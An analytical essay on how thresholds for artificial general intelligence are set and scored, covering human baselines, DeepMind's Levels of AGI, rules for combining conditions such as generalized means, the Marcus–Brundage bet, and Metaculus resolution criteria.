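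Even the median can be a demanding threshold when a system has to reach it on every faculty, because few people do. If scores on ten faculties were normally distributed and each pair correlated at 0.5, about the average for human mental tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

### The same score against different groups

Suppose 1,000 adults with at least an upper secondary education take a test on interpreting the results of medical trials. Of these, 400 have university degrees, and 100 analyze data for a living.

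| Score | All 1,000 adults | 400 graduates | 100 data analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 to 39 | 300 | 90 | 5 |
| 40 to 59 | 250 | 120 | 25 |
| 60 to 79 | 180 | 100 | 45 |
| 80 to 100 | 70 | 50 | 25 |

An AI system that scores 60 outperforms 75% of all the adults and 62.5% of the graduates, but only 30% of the analysts. If the condition is to beat the median, the system passes against a representative sample and against well-educated adults, but fails against skilled ones. It also fails if the threshold is set at 95 on the grounds that three of the 1,000 people scored that high.

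Suppose the people had worked under a tight time limit, and that with more time everyone below the top band would have moved up one band. The system would then outperform only 32.5% of the graduates, so it would fail that comparison too, even though its own performance was the same.

### Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI, a framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with several. It rates a system on performance, which is how well the system does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Morris and colleagues chose the examples below in 2023.

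| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Paying people online to do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
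| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so strength in a few areas doesn't raise it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall.

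The levels help explain why people who say AGI has arrived and people who deny it can both have a point. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's view, that early language models were already general, at Emerging AGI, and the definition in OpenAI's charter three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. They think Competent AGI best matches most other definitions.

Competent AGI doesn't have a stable meaning, however. The original framework requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues, including original co-authors Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, require only the median human level. In the medical trials example, the system that scored 60 meets the newer standard but not the older one. The original paper is also inconsistent about its baseline. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people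 could draw. Since most people can't draw, this is a much weaker claim than being better than 90% of those who can, which is what Expert requires.

The framework also does not specify which tasks count, whether any are compulsory, or what share a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Their definition, however, says only "most". They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system is not AGI at some level, a critic would only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

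Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a finer scale for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to having only two categories, narrow and general, and replaced them with five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that having several levels has a practical advantage because critics have no single threshold to keep moving. But it also finds that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so the laboratory that wrote the framework still decides both.

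### Autonomy on its own scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues instead put it on a separate scale that describes how people use a system. The scale starts at Level 0, which means using no AI. At higher levels, the AI can be a tool (a grammar checker), a consultant (a model that summarizes documents on request), a collaborator (a chess program that someone trains with), an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback, or an agent that works by itself.

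More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose lower ones. Even if cars can drive themselves anywhere, an examiner will still want a learner to drive without help. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticizes the levels for describing how people decide to deploy a system rather than the system's capacity to direct itself. This is true, but Morris and colleagues intended it. They wanted to assess the risks of different ways of using a system, because the same model can be fairly safe as a consultant and dangerous as an agent. Finding out whether a system will set its own goals requires a different test.

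### Where the framework's authors place newer models

The 2023 ratings are now out of date, and the same team does not seem to have published a full set to replace them. A September 2025 revision of the paper kept the ratings and the statement that they described models as of September 2023.

The closest thing to an update is a 2026 remark by Genewein and colleagues that current models are "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", which puts them below Competent AGI. They also mention that AI has helped construct a proof about the equations of fluid flow and has moved a 500,000-line program to a new programming language in under two weeks. These achievements don't conflict with the rating, which depends on a system's performance across most tasks and not on its best results. But the rating is an informal judgment, made without testing any models against a human sample.

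### What justifies a numerical gate

Some proposals set a numerical threshold for every condition. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, rates systems from 0 to 1 on ten properties and sets a minimum for each level. The tenth property, control of a physical body, is optional. The scale starts with scripted office automation at level 0 and reaches "full AGI" at level 4.

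| Property | Level 2, "self-improving AI" | Level 3, "baby AGI" | Level 4, "full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Use of tools | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Revising itself | above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordination | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Accurate predictions about the world | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
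| Output for its cost | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

These numbers look more exact than they are. To get a rating, the tester takes a raw result *r* and places it between a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U*:

rating = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language model as the lower anchor and either a team of experts or the highest score the test allows as the upper one. Suppose a system's raw planning score is 0.70 and the lower anchor is 0.40. If the experts score 0.80, the system's rating is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is enough for level 3. If the tester uses a perfect score of 1.00 instead, the rating is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, which is too low for level 3.

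The meaning of a score depends on the tasks as much as on the anchors. Simple office automation needs an autonomy score of at least 0.95 to reach level 0, which is higher than full AGI needs, because the automation only has to follow a script. Chojecki calls the thresholds defaults that particular fields may tighten, and gives no evidence that anything important changes at a memory score of 0.85 rather than 0.80. The examples that place systems on the scale use synthetic data.

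Some of Chojecki's other requirements have a clearer rationale. A level 4 system must find and install a new kind of tool that improves its performance, and the improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool. Whatever the threshold, removing the tool checks that it caused the improvement. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires consistency in similar gates by using a system's worst result in each family of tests and limiting how far its performance may fall on altered versions of those tests.

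A threshold is easier to defend if something changes when a system reaches it. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, describes an ability that would require different precautions. A median is at least easy to interpret. *Levels of AGI* sets Expert AGI at the 90th percentile, which is harder to justify. The paper associates that level with the displacement of workers, but an employer might well replace people with a system at the 40th percentile if it cost a hundredth as much.

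### How good the human data are

All of these comparisons depend on proper measurements of human performance, which are often missing. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

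Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They showed people 960 two-choice questions from ten of these tests. The 100 participants in the main online study saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Their average accuracy ranged from 66.9% when they saw the image briefly and read the question only afterwards to 81% when they had unlimited time and also read the question beforehand. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people did in the hardest condition, but only six scored higher than people did in the easiest.

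An 80-millisecond glimpse isn't a fair baseline for AGI, so the gap between 13 and six probably exaggerates the problem. But ordinary choices also had large effects. When people could look for as long as they liked, seeing the question first raised their accuracy by 5.2 points. Restoring the original answer options (up to five) on a subset of the questions lowered it by 16 to 21 points.

On V\*, a test of finding small details, the published human score was 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants got at most 60.6%, and guessing would have given 50%. The two studies used different answer formats and sets of questions, and many of the details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size image. The choice of baseline determines whether a model that scored 80% would be far below humans, using the published figure, or far above them, using the new one.

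Pay may affect people's scores less than time and format do. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a study that paid extra for correct answers with a pilot that didn't. Average accuracy was higher with the extra pay in 19 of 27 comparisons, where chance would give 13 or 14, but the improvement was small. Most of the comparisons involved people working with a chatbot, so this is only indirect evidence about people working alone. The effect could be larger on long or tedious tasks, where people are more tempted to give up.

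Small samples are a more basic problem. If a system outperforms five people out of ten, its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81. With 500 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 47 to 53. ARC-AGI-3 had ten people try each game, which is enough to show that people can finish it but not to place a system precisely among them. Estimating high percentiles requires even more people, because in a sample of 100 the 99th percentile depends on just one or two of them. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

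Good human baselines are possible, as *GAIN* (2026) shows. It tests whether models follow a rule that conflicts with a goal, break it or escalate the decision. Researchers recruited people with work experience and had seven of them judge each of 1,200 scenarios. The researchers gave participants the same instructions as the models and included dummy scenarios to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and motivated, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why.

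People also serve as judges in tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so the quality of their judgments matters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how language researchers use human judges to evaluate long texts, reviewing 284 papers manually and more than 1,800 others with AI assistance. Many papers left out important details, including who the judges were and exactly what they judged.

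### A line or a continuous measure

Given this much uncertainty, a tester could report how far a system is above or below people and not declare a pass or a fail. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to do this with a z-score:

*z* = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. On ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02, which is below about 84% of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, for a z-score of 0.47. If the threshold is the human average, Gemini 2.5 Pro fails and Gemini 3 Pro passes. A model that scored 64% would also fail and one that scored 65% would pass, but their z-scores would show that the gap between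 them is much smaller than the gap between the two Gemini models.

A continuous measure still needs a baseline. In the same example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z-score of 1.99 on a mathematics contest relative to the contest's entrants, whom the paper treats as experts. Its score would presumably be higher relative to ordinary adults. The two z-scores are on the same scale but compare the model with different kinds of people.

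Genewein and colleagues see intelligence as a continuum and think they can discuss what comes after AGI without fixing exactly where it begins, which works for their purpose. Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, which is another reason to distrust a sharp threshold. For example, if the threshold is 90% and a system passes exactly 900 of 1,000 tasks, replacing one task it passes with one it fails lowers its score to 89.9%, and it no longer counts as AGI.

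Contracts, safety rules and forecasts need a threshold because somebody has to act or pay when a system crosses it. The people who write them can still ask for the continuous result and its margin of error, and decide in advance what to do if the threshold falls within that margin. For example, a safety rule could take effect as soon as the top of the range reaches the threshold, while a company could reasonably be required to wait until the bottom of the range reaches it before announcing AGI.

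## Combining conditions into one verdict

However carefully a tester sets the thresholds, most systems will meet some conditions and miss others, and someone then has to decide what the mixture amounts to. The invented accounting system passed under two rules and failed under a third with the same four scores. Proposals for AGI mostly use one of these rules:

- Every condition must hold, as in a Metaculus question on general AI that has four conditions.
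- At least *k* of *n* conditions must hold, such as eight out of ten.
- The average score must be high enough, as in the AGI Score.
- The weakest score must be high enough.
- The tester reports the separate results and leaves them uncombined, as in DeepMind's cognitive profiles.

Rules for combining conditions differ mainly in compensability, the extent to which strength on one condition can offset weakness on another. Averaging the scores allows a lot of it, while requiring every condition to be met allows none. Judging by the weakest score is the same as requiring every condition, because the weakest of ten scores is at least 70 exactly when all ten are.

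Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a system gains nothing by exceeding a threshold, but a few failures don't affect the verdict, however bad they are. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten domains at 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of the available points. With a threshold of 40 percent in every domain, GPT-5 meets eight of the ten conditions, even though the zero means that it cannot store any new long-term memories. With a threshold of 70 percent, it meets four.

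One reason to allow some failures is that tests are noisy. If a system is good enough to pass each of ten tests 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) but at least eight about 99% of the time. Anyone who requires every condition to be met therefore needs very reliable tests or a rule about retakes.

Some proposals use different rules at different stages. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* scores each family of tests by its worst result, keeps these scores as a list, and awards a level only if every family clears its threshold. Testers may also calculate a single number, but the list remains the main result.

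### Between the average and the weakest score

Averages and weakest scores look like quite different rules, but a single formula covers both of them and everything in between. The generalized mean of *n* scores is

*M*(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

In words, raise every score to the power *p*, take the ordinary average, and then undo the power. The exponent *p* controls compensability, and lowering it gives weak scores more influence. For a system with one score of 90 and one of 10, the special cases are:

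| Exponent | Name | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | (90 + 10) / 2 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | √(90 × 10) | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) | 18 |
| Toward −∞ | Minimum | The lower score | 10 |

The formula would divide by zero at *p* = 0. But as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together, so mathematicians use that value for *p* = 0.

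In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean because a system could appear general while failing completely at reasoning or memory. He proposes coherent sufficiency, meaning competence in every essential ability, but considers the minimum score too insensitive to be practical because it changes only when the weakest domain does. He therefore averages the generalized mean over every exponent *p* from −1 to 1, which equals the area under the curve divided by its width.

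Fourati applied this to the first published version of GPT-5's profile, which had a mean of 58%.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 goes from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way, without any new test.

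### How much depends on a single zero

The 16% in the middle of GPT-5's row is not its true geometric mean, which is 0 because its scores include a zero. Fourati's formula replaces each zero with 0.000001 to keep the whole result from becoming zero, and Fourati suggests thinking of this constant as the smallest competence a test can detect. The published results are consistent with applying it to scores written as fractions, where 1 is a perfect score. No test result determines which constant is right, and the choice affects the mean considerably. With ten domains, making the constant a thousand times smaller roughly halves GPT-5's mean, while raising it to 0.01 would lift the mean to about 39%.

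The table below shows the effect of the zero in memory storage. It compares the current profile, which has a mean of 57%, with the same profile after memory storage rises from 0 to 30%, a change that Fourati also simulated, and with an imaginary system that is perfect in nine domains and has no memory storage. The last row uses Fourati's constant.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% | Nine domains at 100%, memory storage at 0% |
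|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Coherence measure | about 23 | about 54 | about 38 |

The improvement adds three points to the arithmetic mean but more than doubles the coherence measure. It also puts the improved GPT-5 well ahead of the system that is perfect at everything else. Somebody who thinks an AI without lasting memory is hopeless as a general intelligence may accept that ranking, but others will probably find it strange.

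Most of the fall from 58% to 24% therefore comes from one domain with a score of zero, and much less comes from unevenness across the other domains. Fourati's other example supports this. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on 17 benchmarks in areas such as science, coding and video varied widely, from 23.4% to 95%, but none was close to zero. Its coherence measure was 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of about 72%.

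A domain's score can also rise above zero rather easily. Memory storage has ten points, so passing one item, such as recalling a short story after two days, would raise it from 0 to 10%. That would add one point to GPT-5's arithmetic mean but raise its geometric mean from 0 to about 49%. A grader could have the same effect by counting a product's file of notes as part of the system.

Fourati also argues that the coherence measure agrees better with hard benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored about 18% in the Pro version and 10% in another setting, which is closer to its coherence score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a difficult reasoning test, close to its coherence score of 7%. This is weak evidence, because coherence and the share of puzzles solved are on different scales and there is no particular reason to expect them to match. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched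 a different number.

The paper recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside this measure, because no single number can fully capture general intelligence. It also warns against describing a system that lacks an essential ability as having achieved some fraction of AGI, which presumably applies to both the 24% and 58% figures.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The best-known *k*-of-*n* rule comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and the bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on robots.

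The tasks below are in shortened form. They have no official status yet, because a panel of judges will decide after the deadline.

| Task | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | No known success |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | No known success |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up | No known success |
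| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong in one format: GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No known success |
| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Partial: AI has moved a much larger program to a new language, but it had existing code to work from |
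| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction | No known success |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No known success |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Strong in mathematics: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 10. Turn proofs written for human readers into a form that a computer can check | Strong, though apparently not on the bet's own test |

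Tasks 7 to 9 also require little or no human involvement.

"No known success" relies partly on *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, in which Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. It does not mean that AI has tried and failed. The judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the bet puts at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A system could therefore pass a task that nobody has attempted, perhaps because there is no money in it.

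Most of the strong evidence is newer than Marcus's remark. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and that a computer verified the proof. This is relevant to both discovery and proof-checking. But VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in such research, which could be too much human involvement for task 9.

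For task 10, the bet requires success on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics and use only results that existing libraries of computer-checked math contain or nearly contain. Current systems look capable of this, but success on a few famous proofs doesn't show that they would succeed on 20 ordinary ones.

A generous judge might already accept tasks 4, 9 and 10. Brundage would then need five of the other seven, and six of those involve stories or long pieces of writing. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four tasks by the end of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance.

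Words such as "Nobel-caliber" leave the judges a lot of discretion, and even a plainer condition can be hard to judge. Ajeya Cotra had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she had decided this prediction was clearly wrong, then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

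### What eight out of ten would show

*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presents Marcus and Brundage's list of tasks as things that a well-educated adult can do, but the list includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few adults can do. Marcus and Brundage describe only four of the tasks as things one might expect of an ordinary adult. Two more require expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

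The order of the list suggests that these last four are tasks 7 to 10. If so, a system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and both expert tasks would have six passes and still need two more at the level of the very best humans. Nearly every person would fail this test. Forrester, a consultancy with its own definition of AGI, objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

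That complaint matters only if you treat the list as a minimum requirement. Marcus and Brundage say that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality, which doesn't imply that five passes would be strong evidence against it. Marcus also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a well-educated adult should score 100%, even though the same adult would lose the bet. Both standards can be reasonable if the definition describes AGI and the bet describes evidence that would convince a skeptic.

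### One system or several

Without a further restriction, a developer could meet any list of conditions by building a separate program for each one. People who propose such lists therefore often require a single system to meet all the conditions. OpenAI's charter leaves the loophole open by using the plural "systems".

The AGI Society applied this restriction when it examined the claims about GPT-6 Astra. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had turned it into a form a computer could check. So Astra should get credit for the formalization, relevant to task 10, but not for the discovery.

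Similarly, the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October came from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, pointed out that OpenAI had not described the model's design, procedure or failure rate. He thought it could be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software that doesn't generalize beyond mathematics. Even if the model completes task 9, it may not help with the other tasks on the list.

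The restriction is hard to write because products that people treat as one system often contain several models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which software decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. Suppose a company has three models. One meets conditions 1 to 5, another meets 4 to 8, and the third meets 8 to 10, so none meets more than five. If the company adds a program that sends each request to the right model, customers see a single product that meets all ten.

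Marcus and Brundage compromise. The tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems", but developers may tailor a system to a task at reasonable cost, since people also prepare before they write a screenplay. The judges can also consider how general the successful systems are. These terms rule out ten completely separate systems but don't settle many intermediate cases, including the company with three models.

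A tester could learn more by requiring a fixed configuration, with nobody choosing which component to use, and then adding tasks that need several abilities at once. For example, the system might have to learn a new game, explain it to a beginner, and remember a week later which parts the beginner found difficult. Specialist models that don't share what they learn would probably struggle. If they do share it and succeed, the number of models inside the system matters less.

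### Whether weaknesses limit everything else

The choice between a lenient and a strict rule depends partly on how far a weakness in one ability limits the others. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting memory. Engineers similarly find that the weakest component can limit a whole machine. The paper also cites the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests.

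The correlations are the weakest part of this argument. Good schooling or good health could raise many scores together without any of the abilities depending on the others. Blind people are also one obvious exception. They would score zero on visual processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but can plainly be as intelligent as anyone else. Screen readers and other tools help them with much of what other people do by sight.

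Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both sides. The model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the harness that preserved its reasoning, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes the gap to the software around the model. Poor memory had therefore stopped Astra from winning games it could otherwise win, but a fairly ordinary tool removed this bottleneck.

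But the software made up for Astra's weak memory only within a game. What Astra learns in a session is lost when the session ends, as Forrester notes, so the software would not help a customer who expects the system to remember a correction next month. Tools seem to compensate for a weakness on some tasks and not others, so it is better to test this directly than to build one answer into a formula. If a system with its usual tools succeeds at long projects that depend on memory, its zero on a memory test matters less.

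The right rule also depends on how someone will use the system. An office manager who can send it only the tasks it does well cares mostly about how many such tasks there are, which an average or a count reflects. But if every step of a job has to succeed, the chance of finishing the job is the product of the chances at each step, and the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as that product. Domain scores are not really chances of success, so this argument supports strict rules in general more than any particular number.

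### Weights and the way the list is divided

An average also needs weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% to prioritize breadth, and reasonable alternatives change the result fairly little. Doubling the weight of mathematics raises GPT-5's mean from 57% to about 61%, and doubling the weight of memory storage lowers it to about 52%. Switching to the geometric mean lowers the score to zero under any weights that include memory storage.

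Equal weights are a defensible default, since nobody knows the correct ones and a developer can't easily adjust them to favor a particular model. But they aren't neutral, because whoever divides up the list decides which abilities count twice. Long-term memory, for example, has two of the ten domains, storage and retrieval. The Marcus–Brundage list has separate tasks for movies and novels, which test much the same understanding of stories, but only one task for all of scientific discovery.

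Strict rules are even more sensitive to these divisions. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated long-term memory as one domain, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, the average of 0 and 40%. With no change to the model, its arithmetic mean across the nine domains would be 61%, four points higher than before, and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of zero.

Dividing the list more finely lowers the score. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning from its five components, one of which, adapting to changed rules, was zero. The geometric mean was 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal ones. Fourati concludes that even the overall 24% is too generous. But almost any ability includes some narrow skill that a given system or person lacks, so a strict rule applied to a detailed enough list would give nearly everyone a score of zero.

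## Writing conditions that a forecasting question can be settled by

If every condition must hold, someone has to show that one system meets all of them. This practical problem is worst on forecasting sites, where people predict an event years ahead and later need to agree on the date it happened. The written terms for deciding that date are called resolution criteria.

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, each with four conditions that must all be met. A user called Anthony posted the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on 18 January 2020. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on it, and it was still open in autumn 2026, although models can now do much harder things than most of what it requires.

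### The four conditions and their fine print

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the terms. A "single unified software system" has to do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Consistently pass the kind of Turing test that would earn a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.
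- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the collection called Winogrande. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase.
- Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system may use only images of the pages, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct from the SAT.
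- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

A "unified" system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing a game. Anthony added this requirement to exclude a bundle of specialist programs.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing one meets the criteria. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so Metaculus could decide in 2028 that weakly general AI arrived in 2026.

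### How far each condition has come

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the game. His count fairly summarizes what the models can do, but it would not be enough to resolve the question.

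The Turing test condition is based on a contest that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that the organizers last held the Loebner Prize in 2019, in a very different format. Anthony's condition can still be settled because it requires a test of the same type, not the medal itself. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was about the medal, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous".

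Someone still has to decide what a test of that type involves. Metaculus's administrators noticed that judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the condition requires an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* calls this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the system fail. Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 concerns what Blockchain.News calls a "weak" Turing test, so it may not count.

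Commercial chatbots have an extra handicap in how they refuse requests. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, the model will probably be identifiable by its stiff statement of principles. A developer could presumably train a version that refuses more like a person would, but the terms aren't met until a system passes, even if one that could pass would be easy to build.

The Winograd condition is the least contentious, though it is generous to name GPT-3 as the first system to meet it. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI reported just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on Winogrande. Today's leading models very likely meet the condition, but developers now rarely publish the score.

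The remaining obstacle to meeting the SAT condition is its limit on training data. Developers do not publish complete lists of what they train on, and a model trained on much of the internet was very likely trained on more than ten SAT exams. Models have long been able to reach the required score, which is the 75th percentile (600 out of 800 in 2016), not 75% as Blockchain.News describes it.

The limit was presumably meant to stop a developer from drilling a system on the exam, but only the developer can see whether the training data complies. A tester could prevent drilling just as well by writing a new exam after the model's training had ended, and outsiders could check the result. Under Anthony's terms, though, a model with a perfect score on the new exam would still fail if its training data included ten old ones.

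### An Atari game as the last obstacle

Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and treasure underground, was a standard challenge for AI because a player has to do many things right before earning any points. Anthony had posted a closely related question three years earlier, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017). When it closed to forecasts in August 2018, the forecasters' estimate was June 2019, less than a year away.

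Forecasters were also too optimistic about scores. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked for the highest score that a system without built-in knowledge of the game would reach by February 2023. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points, and even the lower quartile was about 137,000. The best score was 43,791. This doesn't show how close anyone was to exploring all 24 rooms, but it suggests that researchers had largely stopped trying to improve results on the game.

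Language models raised a different problem, which was speed. In the GPT-4 era, the software designer Andy Matuschak thought that a specially tuned version of GPT-4 could meet the first three conditions but responded too slowly to play Montezuma's Revenge in real time. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a leading model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but unlike the skulls in Montezuma's Revenge, nothing in those games moves while the player thinks.

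Slowness may not even matter, because the terms allow the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which could mean a limit on experience. A tester could then pause the game between moves. The terms also don't specify what the system may do before the 100 hours begin. A developer could train it on very similar games for months and then give it 99 hours of Montezuma's Revenge. The three-person vote would probably decide both issues.

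The requirement for a single system makes all this harder. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a test of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, describes the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that learned Atari games. But neither would have met the terms, because GPT-3 couldn't play the games and Agent57 couldn't talk.

A developer could try to settle the question by credibly stating that its model meets all four conditions. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" doesn't settle it, because he mentions none of the conditions. Developers have little reason to make such a statement. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, traders named the game, the unified system and the SAT training data as obstacles, and pointed out that nobody would train a model just to fit the terms.

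### Why the least relevant condition can set the date

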